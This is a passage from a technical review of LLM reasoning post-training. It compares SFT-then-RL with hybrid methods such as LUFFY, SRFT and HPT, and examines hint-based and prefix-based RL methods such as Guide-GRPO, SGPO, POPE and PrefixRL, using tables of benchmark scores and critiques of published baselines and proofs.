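The close match between the last two rows is good evidence that the repairs are correct. But the bugs may not fully explain why the published baseline is so weak. The SFT scores in *MOER* average 44.4% on these six tests, nearly 4 points below even the buggy run. They probably come from Yan and colleagues' paper, since *MOER*'s scores for pure RL match theirs on all nine tests. The original run may have scored lower because it used more micro-batches per update and so lost more data. Differences in evaluation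 could also contribute.

The training settings also weakened SRFT's SFT baseline. Fu and colleagues ran SFT with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size used for LUFFY and ReLIFT. When Limozin and colleagues tried both sets of settings in working software, SFT averaged 48.3% with Fu and colleagues' settings and 53.8% with the LUFFY and ReLIFT settings. SRFT's reported scores average 55.9% on the same tests, so its lead over SFT alone shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1 with the LUFFY and ReLIFT settings.

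The evidence is weaker for the other two questioned baselines, those for ReLIFT and HPT. Ma and colleagues have not released ReLIFT's exact SFT configuration, and Lv and colleagues do not describe HPT's in detail. Limozin and colleagues assume that both baselines used affected software.

### The corrected scores

For the full recipe, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned the model for three passes over the 46,000 traces and then ran GRPO for 500 steps on the same problems. They repeated both stages three times with different random seeds. They also reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each, and took the other hybrid scores from the original papers:

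| Method | Six mathematics tests, % | Three non-mathematical tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 RL steps | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 RL steps | **57.0** | 59.9 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| LUFFY, as reported | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, as reported | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT, as reported | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT, as reported | 53.2 | **62.5** |

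In mathematics, SFT-then-RL scores 10.7 points higher than the rerun of LUFFY and 8.2 points higher than the rerun of ReLIFT. These leads may be overstated, because the LUFFY rerun scored 3.8 points below the published result. SFT-then-RL also leads SRFT's published score by 3.8 points, and that comparison does not depend on whether Limozin and colleagues ran any hybrid correctly. LUFFY and ReLIFT were each rerun only once, which is a limitation, but the three SFT-then-RL averages had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so the random seed is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

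SRFT still leads by 2.6 points outside mathematics. Most of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, where SRFT answers about a dozen more correctly. Lv and colleagues also failed to reproduce SRFT's mathematics results, which is another reason for caution.

The RL stage matters most for these general tests. After SFT alone, the model scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as random guessing on four-choice questions. RL on mathematics problems raised this to 40.6%. It also shortened the model's solutions during training, from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700.

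### A larger gap on Llama

The hybrids did much worse on the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Limozin and colleagues report averages over five tests of 43.7% for SFT-then-RL, 33.9% for SFT alone, and 21.5% for HPT, the best hybrid. Their reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT averaged 14.4% and 15.6%. The scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from the original papers, which used a simpler prompt. The prompt might account for some of the difference, but LUFFY and ReLIFT had the same prompt as SFT-then-RL and scored lowest.

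Training rewards suggest why. After SFT, the Llama model earned a reward on about 60% of its attempts at the start of RL. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. LUFFY's one correct trace per group restores a learning signal, but most of the other attempts still fail, and gradient starvation limits what the model learns from the trace. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reward after SFT started above 80%. The post-SFT figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the model had already seen a solution to each training problem three times.

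The methods also differ in how many outside traces they train on. The SFT stage of SFT-then-RL makes three passes over the dataset, or about 138,000 traces counting repeats. LUFFY uses one trace for each of 128 problems at every step, or 64,000 in all, and ReLIFT's supervised updates use fewer than 9,000. Separating the stages may therefore be only part of the reason SFT-then-RL performs better. A hybrid with as much supervised training early on might close some of the gap, though it would then closely resemble SFT-then-RL.

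### The cost in compute

Limozin and colleagues estimate training compute in floating-point operations. For a model with $N$ parameters, training on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, and generating them takes another $2ND$. SFT takes little compute by this measure because the model does not have to generate eight rollouts per problem.

| Method | Operations, × 10¹⁹ |
|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 RL steps | 3.63 |
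| LUFFY | 6.65 |
| ReLIFT | 8.76 |

The short run used a learning rate five times as high in the RL stage. In mathematics, it scored only 1.4 points below the 500-step run and still beat every hybrid. The published compute estimates leave out the 500-step run, which would take about 14.5 × 10¹⁹ operations by the same formula, more than twice as many as LUFFY. The claim that SFT-then-RL performs better and uses less compute therefore depends on the short run.

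These figures include the compute for training the smaller model on DeepSeek-R1's traces but not for generating them, which is reasonable for an existing public dataset. If a developer had to generate the traces, that would add about the same amount of compute to SFT-then-RL and LUFFY, since both use the whole dataset. It could add much less to ReLIFT, which needs a solution only when the model fails.

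### Starting a hybrid from a fine-tuned model

Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that a hybrid stage might still help after good SFT. They note that none of the papers they examined tried this, since doing so would undercut the case for a single stage. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already tried it in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 889,000 traces until its progress leveled off, then continued with plain RL or one of three hybrids: LUFFY, SRFT or HPT (which they call UPT). Plain RL did best, and SRFT failed to converge stably.

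This was a hard test for the hybrid methods because the teacher's traces they used came from the same 889,000 traces the model had already been trained on, and so contained little that was new to it. A more useful experiment would hold back the traces for the hardest problems until the second stage.

When Ding and colleagues started from the untrained model, pure RL peaked at 74.3% and LUFFY at 72.7%, compared with 78.1% for SFT-then-RL. More than half of their test problems are grade-school arithmetic, so these scores can't be compared with those above. The hybrids also had only about 37,000 traces, though they stopped improving before finishing one pass through them. With a small compute budget, LUFFY and pure RL reached about 71.5%, ahead of SFT alone at 69.8%. HPT and LUFFY also learned efficiently on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model most hybrid papers use for their main results, but HPT lost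 this advantage on the general-purpose Qwen model.

Results on the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 help to show how much the number of traces matters:

| Training | Traces available | Average, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3 |
| Pure RL | 0 | 2.2 |
| LUFFY | about 37,000 | 8.5 |
| HPT | about 37,000 | 12.2 |
| SFT | 1,000 | 24.0 |
| SFT | 102,000 | 53.2 |
| SFT | 889,000 | 67.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 889,000 | 68.7 |

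More traces clearly help, but SFT on only 1,000 hand-picked traces scored twice as high as the better hybrid. A shortage of data therefore cannot be the hybrids' main problem here. RL added only 1.6 points to the best SFT model, so nearly all of the improvement on this small model came from SFT.

Ding and colleagues also varied when RL began. They recommend training with SFT until the loss on held-out traces stops falling, or slightly longer for small or easy datasets. By fitting curves to the Qwen results, they estimate that RL would eventually reach 85.7% after a long SFT stage but only 81.1% after a short one. Both figures are extrapolations, well above any score reached in the comparison of methods. With far too much SFT on an easy dataset, the model began to overfit, and RL could then improve it much less.

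In the OnePO paper, Chen and colleagues tested two hybrids after a much lighter SFT stage, on 2,000 medical answers. Ordinary mixed-policy RL improved the model at first and then leveled off, while a version with OnePO's rule for when to stop using the teacher kept improving. Because both were hybrids, the experiment does not show whether either would have beaten plain RL from the same starting point.

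### Baselines in later work

The developers of the five hybrids do not appear to have replied publicly to Limozin and colleagues, and newer hybrid papers have been slow to adopt the stronger baseline. Three of them appeared in October 2026, six months after the correction:

- *MOER* uses the same model and data but lists SFT at 44.1% and SFT-then-RL at 48.2%. Its own method averages 49.1%, which is below the corrected score for SFT alone. It does not cite the correction.
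- PICO's main comparisons are with GRPO, three hybrids and a self-distillation method. Wang and colleagues do not include SFT-then-RL among them.
- OnePO does have an SFT-then-RL baseline. Chen and colleagues report a lead of 2.7 points over it on the medical test HealthBench.

The weak baseline also affects *MOER*'s conclusion about generalization. The paper's SFT-then-RL model averages 44.8% on the three non-mathematical tests, which *MOER* takes as a sign of overfitting during SFT. The corrected recipe averages 59.9% on the same tests, slightly above MOER's 59.0%.

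OnePO's result is the best recent evidence for a hybrid, but its final model far surpassed its teacher, so imitating that teacher first may have been a poor start. The evidence in mathematics is not entirely one-sided either, since Shi and colleagues found that LUFFY outperformed SFT-then-RL on two of three models.

### Preserving variety during SFT

A common argument for hybrids is that SFT makes the model too certain of the teacher's wording, which leaves RL with fewer alternatives to explore. If so, a developer could change the SFT stage instead of merging it with RL. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CurioSFT.

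The first experiment added an entropy bonus to the SFT loss. A small bonus had almost no effect, and a large one pushed some predictions towards random choice. A moderate bonus raised entropy but not the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. The bonus also made the model less certain of names and numbers that it should get right.

CurioSFT gives the model an extra target to match, made from its own predictions. A slowly updated copy of the model predicts each token, and the method flattens that prediction by dividing the logits $z$ by a temperature $\hat\tau$ above 1:

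$$\pi(y;\hat\tau) = \frac{\exp(z_y/\hat\tau)}{\sum_{v}\exp(z_{v}/\hat\tau)}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, a temperature of 1.5 changes them to about 0.70, 0.27 and 0.04. The plausible second choice gains the most probability, and the order stays the same. The training loss is the usual SFT loss plus a penalty for differing from this flatter distribution.

The method chooses the temperature separately for each token. If $H_t$ is the copy's entropy at token $t$, the target entropy is higher by

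$$\Delta_t = \frac{0.5}{1 + \exp(-2\,(H_t - 1.2))}$$

The target increase is only 0.04 when the model is sure of a token, with entropy near 0. It is 0.42 at an entropy of 2, where several continuations look reasonable. The temperature must stay between 1.1 and 1.5, so the actual change can differ from the target.

On the shared dataset with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CurioSFT averaged 51.0% on the six mathematics tests, compared with 48.5% for ordinary SFT. After 500 steps of GRPO, the lead grew to 5.0 points, as one would expect if the first stage had preserved useful alternatives.

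However, the ordinary SFT baseline is again low, at 3.7 points below the corrected 52.2%. CurioSFT itself is 1.2 points below the corrected figure. On four of the five mathematics tests that appear in both papers' tables, the baseline is within a point of Limozin and colleagues' buggy OpenRLHF run. That does not prove that Wang and colleagues used affected software, and their evaluation settings were slightly different. But nobody has yet shown that CurioSFT improves on a properly trained SFT model.

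The role of entropy is also uncertain. In the CurioSFT experiments, ordinary SFT ended with an entropy of 0.31, about twice the untrained model's 0.15. GEM, another SFT variant, ended with higher entropy than CurioSFT (0.66 versus 0.43) but scored lower. In Limozin and colleagues' corrected runs, entropy stayed roughly constant throughout RL, and accuracy still rose by 4.8 points.

### A different kind of first stage

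Another way to improve the first stage is to let the student write the text. In *on-policy distillation*, the student produces its own rollouts and the teacher scores every token in them. The token's advantage is

$$d_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The update favors tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does. This gives feedback on every token even when all the rollouts fail, and the student learns from situations that it actually gets into.

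Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Beats Joint*, used this signal to compare separate and combined training directly. Their student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and their teacher an eight-billion-parameter one. All the methods had the same number of training steps:

| Training | Three logic tasks, % | Four mathematics tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | 49.4 | 28.4 |
| Distillation only | 53.9 | 31.0 |
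| Both, with the teacher used only when every rollout fails | 53.9 | 28.9 |
| Both, with the teacher's weight gradually reduced | 68.9 | 30.0 |
| Distillation for 60 steps, then RL | **80.6** | **31.8** |

The two-stage version performed clearly best on logic and was statistically tied with the three strongest alternatives in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that distillation raised the share of problems the model could solve given many attempts, and that RL then made those solutions more frequent. When they combined the distillation and RL signals, the updates partly conflicted.

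They also found that distillation prepared the model for RL better than SFT did, and that its advantage grew during RL. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports the same ranking, even where distillation had raised accuracy only slightly before RL began. But the method needs a teacher that can score the student's rollouts throughout the first stage, so a fixed collection of traces like the one in the shared setting is not enough.

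## Hints given after failure: Guide-GRPO

A teacher can also help before the student writes anything. In Guide-GRPO, which Nath and colleagues introduced alongside their breakdown of RL's gains, the teacher adds a few sentences of advice to the prompt. The student still writes the whole solution, so the solution should be much closer to the student's usual output than another model's trace would be.

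One example in the Guide-GRPO paper starts with a right triangle whose legs are 3 and 4. Each corner in turn moves parallel to the opposite side, which produces another right triangle with one leg of 1. Without a hint, the model assumed that the two triangles were similar and gave the other leg as 4/5. When given the hint that these moves leave the area unchanged, the model set the area of the new triangle to 6 and found the correct length, 12.

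### One update with a hint

For each problem, Guide-GRPO works as follows:

1. The policy writes $k$ rollouts from the plain prompt, with $k = 8$ in the experiments.
2. If all of them fail, it writes $k$ more with a hint in the prompt.
3. The algorithm computes advantages over all the rollouts together.
4. It updates the policy as if every rollout had come from the plain prompt.

If all eight plain rollouts fail and four of the eight hinted ones succeed, the mean reward is 0.25. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the twelve failures gets −0.58.

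The last step needs a special importance ratio. For a hinted rollout, it is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})}$$

where $h$ is the hint. The denominator includes the hint because the policy saw it when it wrote the token. The numerator leaves it out because the model will have no hints when it is tested. The ratio therefore gives less weight to steps that the hint made more common.

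LUFFY had to set the teacher's probability to 1, whereas Guide-GRPO uses actual values for both probabilities. But gradient starvation occurs again, because the steps that most needed the hint still get the weakest updates. Nath and colleagues add a reshaping function, similar in purpose to LUFFY's, that gives more weight to tokens with small ratios. They report modest gains from it but did not test it systematically.

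Training was unstable if the ratio's denominator left out the hint. It also diverged after about 50 steps if the algorithm clipped the ratios, so Nath and colleagues removed the clip. They argue that clipping inflates the small ratios of hinted tokens. But in the standard formula, a clipped token contributes no gradient, and tokens with ratios below 0.8 lose their gradient only in failed rollouts. Clipping would therefore remove much of the push away from failed hinted attempts but keep the push towards successful ones. This imbalance is at least as plausible a cause of the divergence.

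### What the efficiency theorem implies

Nath and colleagues also offer a theorem that Guide-GRPO learns faster than GRPO. For a small step size $\eta$, Guide-GRPO's expected gain in success on the set $U$ of unsolved problems exceeds GRPO's, to first order, by

$$\eta \sum_{q \in U} p_q\, \tilde A_q\, (1-p_q)^k$$

Here $p_q$ is the success rate on problem $q$ without a hint, and $\tilde A_q$ is the average advantage of the hinted rollouts. For each problem, this extra term is the probability that all $k$ plain rollouts fail, times $\tilde A_q$, times $p_q$. The theorem assumes that $\tilde A_q$ is positive on average. This assumption is mild because, when all $k$ plain rollouts fail, any hinted success raises the hinted rollouts' average reward above the group's.

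The final factor matters most for sparse rewards. If $p_q$ is exactly zero, the extra term is zero, however good the hint is. For a given hinted advantage and $k = 8$, the term is largest when the model solves the problem about once in nine attempts. It is about 5 times smaller at a success rate of 1%, 44 times smaller at 0.1%, and more than 40,000 times smaller at one in a million. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect hints to help on problems the model never or almost never solves.

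The model may still learn such problems, because a gain proportional to $p_q$ compounds over many steps, and updates for other problems can also raise $p_q$. But the proof leaves the importance ratio out of the final update. This ratio tends to be smallest where the hint is most needed, so real growth could be much slower.

The proof also treats the hinted rollout and the model's own correct solution as the same text, so making one more likely automatically makes the other more likely. It ignores interference between problems. A supporting lemma is meant to show that giving hints only after failure works better than giving them every time, but its last inequality has the wrong sign. The evidence for Guide-GRPO therefore comes from its experiments.

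### Results with GPT-4o's hints

Nath and colleagues trained on about 94,000 problems from OpenR1-Math-220k. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, read each problem's human-written solution and wrote three to five hints, from general to more direct, under instructions not to give away calculations. Besides ordinary GRPO, the comparisons include SFT on the human solutions and a filtered GRPO that drops groups with no learning signal. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests, without hints:

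| Model and context length | Method | pass@1, % | pass@16, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,000 tokens | Untrained | 38.4 | 58.1 |
| | SFT | 40.4 | 53.8 |
| | GRPO | 49.3 | 67.1 |
| | Filtered GRPO | 47.9 | 66.4 |
| | Guide-GRPO | **51.0** | **70.2** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8,000 tokens | GRPO | 49.3 | 68.4 |
| | Guide-GRPO | **49.6** | **72.2** |
| 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 8,000 tokens | GRPO | 52.9 | 71.8 |
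| | Guide-GRPO | **56.3** | **74.1** |

The paper claims gains of up to 4 points. The largest is in pass@16 for the 7B model with the longer context, whose pass@1 rose by only 0.3 points. The 32B model's 3.4-point gain in pass@1 is also less reliable than it looks, because more than half of it comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. When every problem counts equally, the three pass@1 gains range from 1.1 to 1.9 points.

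Guide-GRPO also generates twice as many rollouts for each problem it fails, while the GRPO runs did not get this extra sampling. The paper does not compare Guide-GRPO with SFT on reasoning traces followed by RL, the recipe that beat the hybrid methods in the shared setting.

The timing of the hints had a much larger effect. Giving them whenever fewer than a quarter of the rollouts succeeded lowered average pass@1 from 51.0% to 50.5%. Giving them on every problem lowered it to 41.0%, about 8 points below GRPO without hints.

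### How much a hint should reveal

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion about timing with their method, NuRL. Each model wrote its own hints before training, with the correct answer in view. NuRL runs ordinary GRPO until it stops improving and only then gives hints, again only when every rollout for a problem has failed. It beat GRPO by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average across three models. Extra sampling does not explain these gains, because GRPO had 16 rollouts for every problem, while NuRL used 16 only after a failure.

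The Guide-GRPO paper also compared four kinds of hint. General cues about the knowledge required worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, then an explanation of the correct answer. Giving the answer itself worked worst, because the model learned to copy it.

NuRL also raised pass@1024 on GPQA from about 64% with GRPO to 69.7%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that NuRL raises the upper limit on what the model can solve. But GPQA questions have four choices, so random guessing would score almost 100% with 1,024 attempts. A higher score may only mean that the model varies its answers more.

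*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the least revealing hint that works. It gives no hints for the first 15% of training. After that, a model that fails a problem gets a relevant concept, then a plan, then a concrete calculation, until a rollout succeeds. That rollout replaces one of the failures. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way averaged 50.9% on seven tests, compared with 45.2% with GRPO. But when Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the method on three other models in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, it scored slightly below GRPO in mathematics on all three.

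### Whether the update should include the hint

Scaf-GRPO includes the hint in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance ratio. The ratio therefore starts at 1 and the update is on-policy, but the update trains the model to solve a problem *with the hint present*. Zhang and colleagues report that a ratio like Guide-GRPO's, with the hint only in the denominator, destabilized training.

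Liao and colleagues' method, SAGE, also keeps the hint in the update. The model writes progressively stronger hints for itself from a reference solution. They tested this choice on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had never solved during ordinary training. Average accuracy was 59.2% with the hint in the update and 56.5% without it. This is evidence against simply deleting the hint, but the variant they describe lacks Guide-GRPO's correction, so the comparison doesn't test Guide-GRPO directly. SAGE beat GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 points in mathematics on three models, and training took 2.3 times as long on the one model they timed.

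Other researchers still remove the hint. *Beacon* (2026), a method for models that reason about images with code, generates rollouts with hints, then restores the original prompt for the update so that the model does not learn to rely on the hints.

### Learning to succeed only when hinted

Reliance on hints is the main risk of all these methods. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *hint reliance* of a rollout as

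$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, h) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If $\bar r$ is its average over correct hinted rollouts, and $p_h$ and $p$ are the success rates with and without the hint, they prove that

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\bar r}$$

If a model succeeds 50% of the time with the hint, an average reliance of 2 guarantees a success rate of at least 6.8% without it, but an average reliance of 10 guarantees only 0.002%. A 1,000-token solution has a reliance of about 10 if the hint makes each token 1% more likely.

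Xia and colleagues call this a transfer bound, but it describes the model before the update, not what the model will learn from the update. The bound is also awkward for sparse rewards, because an effective hint on the hardest problems can't have low reliance. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts and a hint raises that to 50%, the reliance must be at least 13.

Their method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints that produce a mixture of successes and failures while keeping reliance per token low. One problem asks for the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. HiLL's hint was to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate it, and 13% of rollouts succeeded. Without the penalty on reliance, the hint writer set up the coordinates and equations itself, and 38% succeeded. The penalty nevertheless improved the final models:

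| Model | GRPO, % | HiLL without the penalty, % | HiLL, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 |

These are averages over six mathematics tests. Each HiLL training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of harm in *Teach to Learn*. They trained Qwen3-8B with the hint left in the update and found that the gradients for hinted and unhinted solving were often nearly at right angles, so progress on one did little for the other. Giving several hints per failed problem sped up early learning, but accuracy without hints later declined.

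Their remedy, HATCH, reduces the weight on hinted rollouts as the unhinted ones become informative. If $f$ is the share of problems with no successes and $m$ the share with both successes and failures, both smoothed over recent steps, the weight is proportional to $(f/(f+m))^5$. It falls by a factor of about 8 as $m$ rises from zero to half of $f$. Average accuracy on nine tests was 53.8% with this rule, 47.6% with ordinary GRPO, which uses no hints, and 45.0% with a fixed weight on hinted rollouts.

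The effect was much smaller in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), where models averaged 62.6 when hints were gradually withdrawn and 60.8 when hints stayed fixed. The modestly lower score with fixed hints is what we would expect if models became dependent on hints, although the paper presents the result as evidence that they do not.

### Training the model to do without the strategy

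Strategy-Guided Policy Optimization (SGPO), which Shi and colleagues introduced in June 2026, makes removing the hint part of the training objective. DeepSeek-R1 solves each problem, then writes a hint that describes its strategy (the problem type, technique, and general steps) without calculations or the answer. The student writes eight rollouts without the hint and four with it, whether or not the first eight fail.

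The eight plain rollouts get an ordinary GRPO update. From the correct guided rollouts, SGPO picks the one that the student would have been most likely to write without help. At each token, it compares the student's predictions with and without the strategy $s$:

$$d_t = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \bigr)$$

Training lowers $d_t$ by changing only the second distribution, so the model learns to make the same predictions without the strategy as it would with it. This mainly affects tokens where the strategy changes the prediction, and has little effect on routine wording.

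SGPO's signal is stronger than Guide-GRPO's on unlikely tokens. If the strategy raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5, SGPO pushes on its logit with a strength of 0.45, before weighting. For the same token, Guide-GRPO's ratio of 0.1 gives a push of about 0.095, before the advantage and any reshaping. But SGPO skips every token where $d_t$ exceeds 1, so it discards some of the largest changes the strategy makes, such as a rise from 0.001 to 0.5. The limit seems necessary, because removing it lowered the average score from 52.1% to 48.7%.

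SGPO also weights each problem by how much the strategy helped. With success rates $p_s$ with the strategy and $p$ without it, the weight is

$$\alpha = \text{clip}\left( 0.5 \cdot \frac{p_s - p + 0.1}{p + 0.1},\; 0,\; 0.8 \right)$$

The weight is at its maximum of 0.8 when no plain rollout succeeds and two of the four guided ones do, but it is only 0.08 when half of each group succeeds. If all the guided rollouts fail, there is nothing to distill, and if all the plain rollouts fail too, the model still learns nothing from the problem.

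Shi and colleagues compared SGPO with other methods on four mathematics tests. All the RL methods started from the same short SFT stage:

| Model | SFT, then GRPO, % | HPT, % | LUFFY, % | SGPO, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.9 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.2 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 27.6 |

SGPO beats SFT-then-RL by 2.2 to 3.0 points, and this comparison is a better test than Guide-GRPO received. However, the SFT stage used only about 2,800 problems, compared with 46,000 in Limozin and colleagues' corrected runs, and a longer SFT stage might have narrowed the gap.

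Another comparison on the 7B model tests SGPO's method of removing the strategy. When Shi and colleagues replaced the comparison of predictions with ordinary SFT on the same guided rollouts, the average fell to 49.3%, slightly below the score without any strategies. Training the model to copy its own correct solutions without the strategy in the prompt therefore brought no benefit.

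## Starting attempts from part of a solution: POPE and PrefixRL

A teacher can also give the model the opening of a correct solution and let it write the rest. In the earlier example of twenty choices, each right half the time, an attempt from scratch succeeds about once in a million tries, but one that starts with the first fifteen choices already correct succeeds once in 32. Two methods from 2026, POPE and PrefixRL, use such openings, or *prefixes*, on problems that the model almost never solves.

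Both methods put the prefix in the prompt and train only on the text that the model writes, so they don't train the model to reproduce the prefix. The importance ratio of every trained token starts at 1, which avoids the gradient starvation that affects LUFFY and Guide-GRPO. But the model trains with help that it will not have when tested, so the methods work only if what it learns carries over to the original problem.

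### Resets in earlier reinforcement learning

A *reset* starts an attempt from a chosen state instead of the usual beginning. RL researchers have used resets since at least the early 2000s. In 2018, Salimans and Chen taught an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, from a single demonstration. The agent started near the end of the demonstration, and its starting point moved earlier as it learned. Go-Explore, another method for such games, records the states it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Go-Explore has to discover these states, whereas the language-model methods take them from a known solution.

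Resetting a game requires saving and restoring the simulator. A language model's state is the text so far, so pasting a prefix into the prompt is enough to reset it. Qu and colleagues do not consider POPE a strict reset, because the model can go back over the prefix and start again. Their explanation of why the method works depends on the model being able to do this.

### How POPE chooses a prefix

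POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) uses human-written solutions to the 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in any of 128 attempts. Before training, Qu and colleagues cut each solution at several evenly spaced points and let the model continue from each cut. They keep the shortest prefix that leads to at least one success. If none does, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. A longer prefix would make success more likely but leave the model less to work out for itself.

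The prompt contains the problem, the prefix, and an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. Training uses equal numbers of hard problems with and without prefixes, and each problem keeps the same prefix throughout.

In one of the problems, $n$ positive numbers are arranged in a circle. Each number is divided by the square root of the sum of its own square and the squares of the next $k$ numbers, and the task is to find the smallest upper bound on the sum of these $n$ fractions when $n$ is at least $4k$. The prefix ends after suggesting the sequence $1, x, x^2, \dots$ with a small $x$ as a way to find a lower bound on this value. The model can then work out that as $x$ approaches 0, $n-k$ of the fractions approach 1 and the other $k$ approach 0, so the answer must be at least $n-k$. It still has to show that no sequence gives a sum above $n-k$, although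 the checker grades only the final answer.

### Why the learning might carry over

Qu and colleagues divide a hard problem into two tasks: reaching a promising state and finishing from there. The prefix puts the model in a promising state, so the model earns some rewards and learns to finish. When it then attempts the original problem without a prefix, it only has to reach a similar state to have a good chance of succeeding.

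The model would almost never write the prefix itself, so it must reach such a state another way. Qu and colleagues argue that it can do so through backtracking. When a reasoning model continues from a prefix, it often restates the problem, checks the given steps or starts over. Because the model writes this text itself, a successful attempt reinforces it. The text also resembles what the model might write when starting the original problem without the prefix. The exact wording may matter little, because different texts can put the network in similar internal states.

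To test this explanation, the researchers told the model to use the prefix without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning it. The model then solved more problems with a prefix than with the usual instruction, but its pass@32 without a prefix was lower. This is the expected result if the explanation is right, because the new instruction discourages the text that attempts with and without a prefix share. The instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways, so the test does not fully isolate backtracking.

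Qu and colleagues also compared written solutions to the problem above. The model trained with the usual instruction looked for extreme cases, as in the prefix, but did not use the sequence $1, x, x^2, \dots$. The model trained with the modified instruction took a different approach. The comparison covers only one problem, but it suggests that the first model learned the general strategy without memorizing the prefix.

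### Results on problems the model had failed 128 times

The next table shows scores without prefixes, on the hard training problems and on HMMT 2025, a student competition usually considered harder than AIME:

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1, % | Hard problems, pass@16, % | HMMT 2025, pass@1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| Plain RL | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| POPE | **15.5** | **42.5** | 37.8 |
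| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| SFT on prefixes and the model's own completions | 5.1 | 24.5 | 30.1 |
| Plain RL, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0 | 36.4 | **40.5** |

Plain RL solved some of the problems despite the 128 failures. POPE solved about 25 more of the 256 problems than plain RL in pass@16, but its lead in pass@1 was only 1.9 points. These are training problems, so the scores show how well each method learns them, and HMMT is the better test of general ability.

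The difference in pass@1 is much larger with 1,000 easy problems in the mixture. POPE's pass@1 falls only from 15.5% to 14.0%, largely avoiding the drop that Qu and colleagues attribute to ray interference. This matters because large training sets usually contain many problems the model can already solve. On AIME 2025, which is closer in difficulty to the easy problems, POPE and plain RL both score about 62% with this mixture.

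The SFT scores in the table are harder to interpret because they may come from models that had only SFT. Qu and colleagues introduce the two baselines as SFT followed by RL, but later discuss adding RL as a further experiment. In that experiment, RL after SFT made hardly any more of the hard problems solvable than plain RL did. They also tried LUFFY with the human solutions but could not get it to train stably.

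### PrefixRL and its objective

PrefixRL comes from *Reuse your FLOPs*, by Setlur, Wang and colleagues. Earlier training runs have often used many floating-point operations (FLOPs) on hard problems, and PrefixRL reuses the few correct traces they produced.

In the main experiments, the traces came from the model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on a public collection of long reasoning traces. They chose 1,000 problems that this model had not solved in 512 attempts, then kept sampling until it produced one correct trace for each. They cut each trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They then trained the model on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals.

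If $D$ is the set of original problems and $D_{\text{pre}}$ the set of prefixed ones, PrefixRL maximizes

$$\sum_{x' \in D_{\text{pre}}} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\, r(x', y) \;+\; \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y)$$

where $r$ is the verifiable reward. The second sum is the ordinary RL objective.

Adding the first sum might seem to risk producing a model that is good at finishing solutions but poor at starting them. The consistency theorem rules this out for the best possible policies: any policy that maximizes the combined objective also maximizes the ordinary one. It makes two assumptions:

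- Every trace is correct.
- Some policy that the model could represent reproduces every trace with probability 1.

The proof uses the policy in the second assumption, which gets the maximum reward of 1 on every problem, with or without a prefix. Any policy that achieves the same total must therefore also get a reward of 1 on every original problem.

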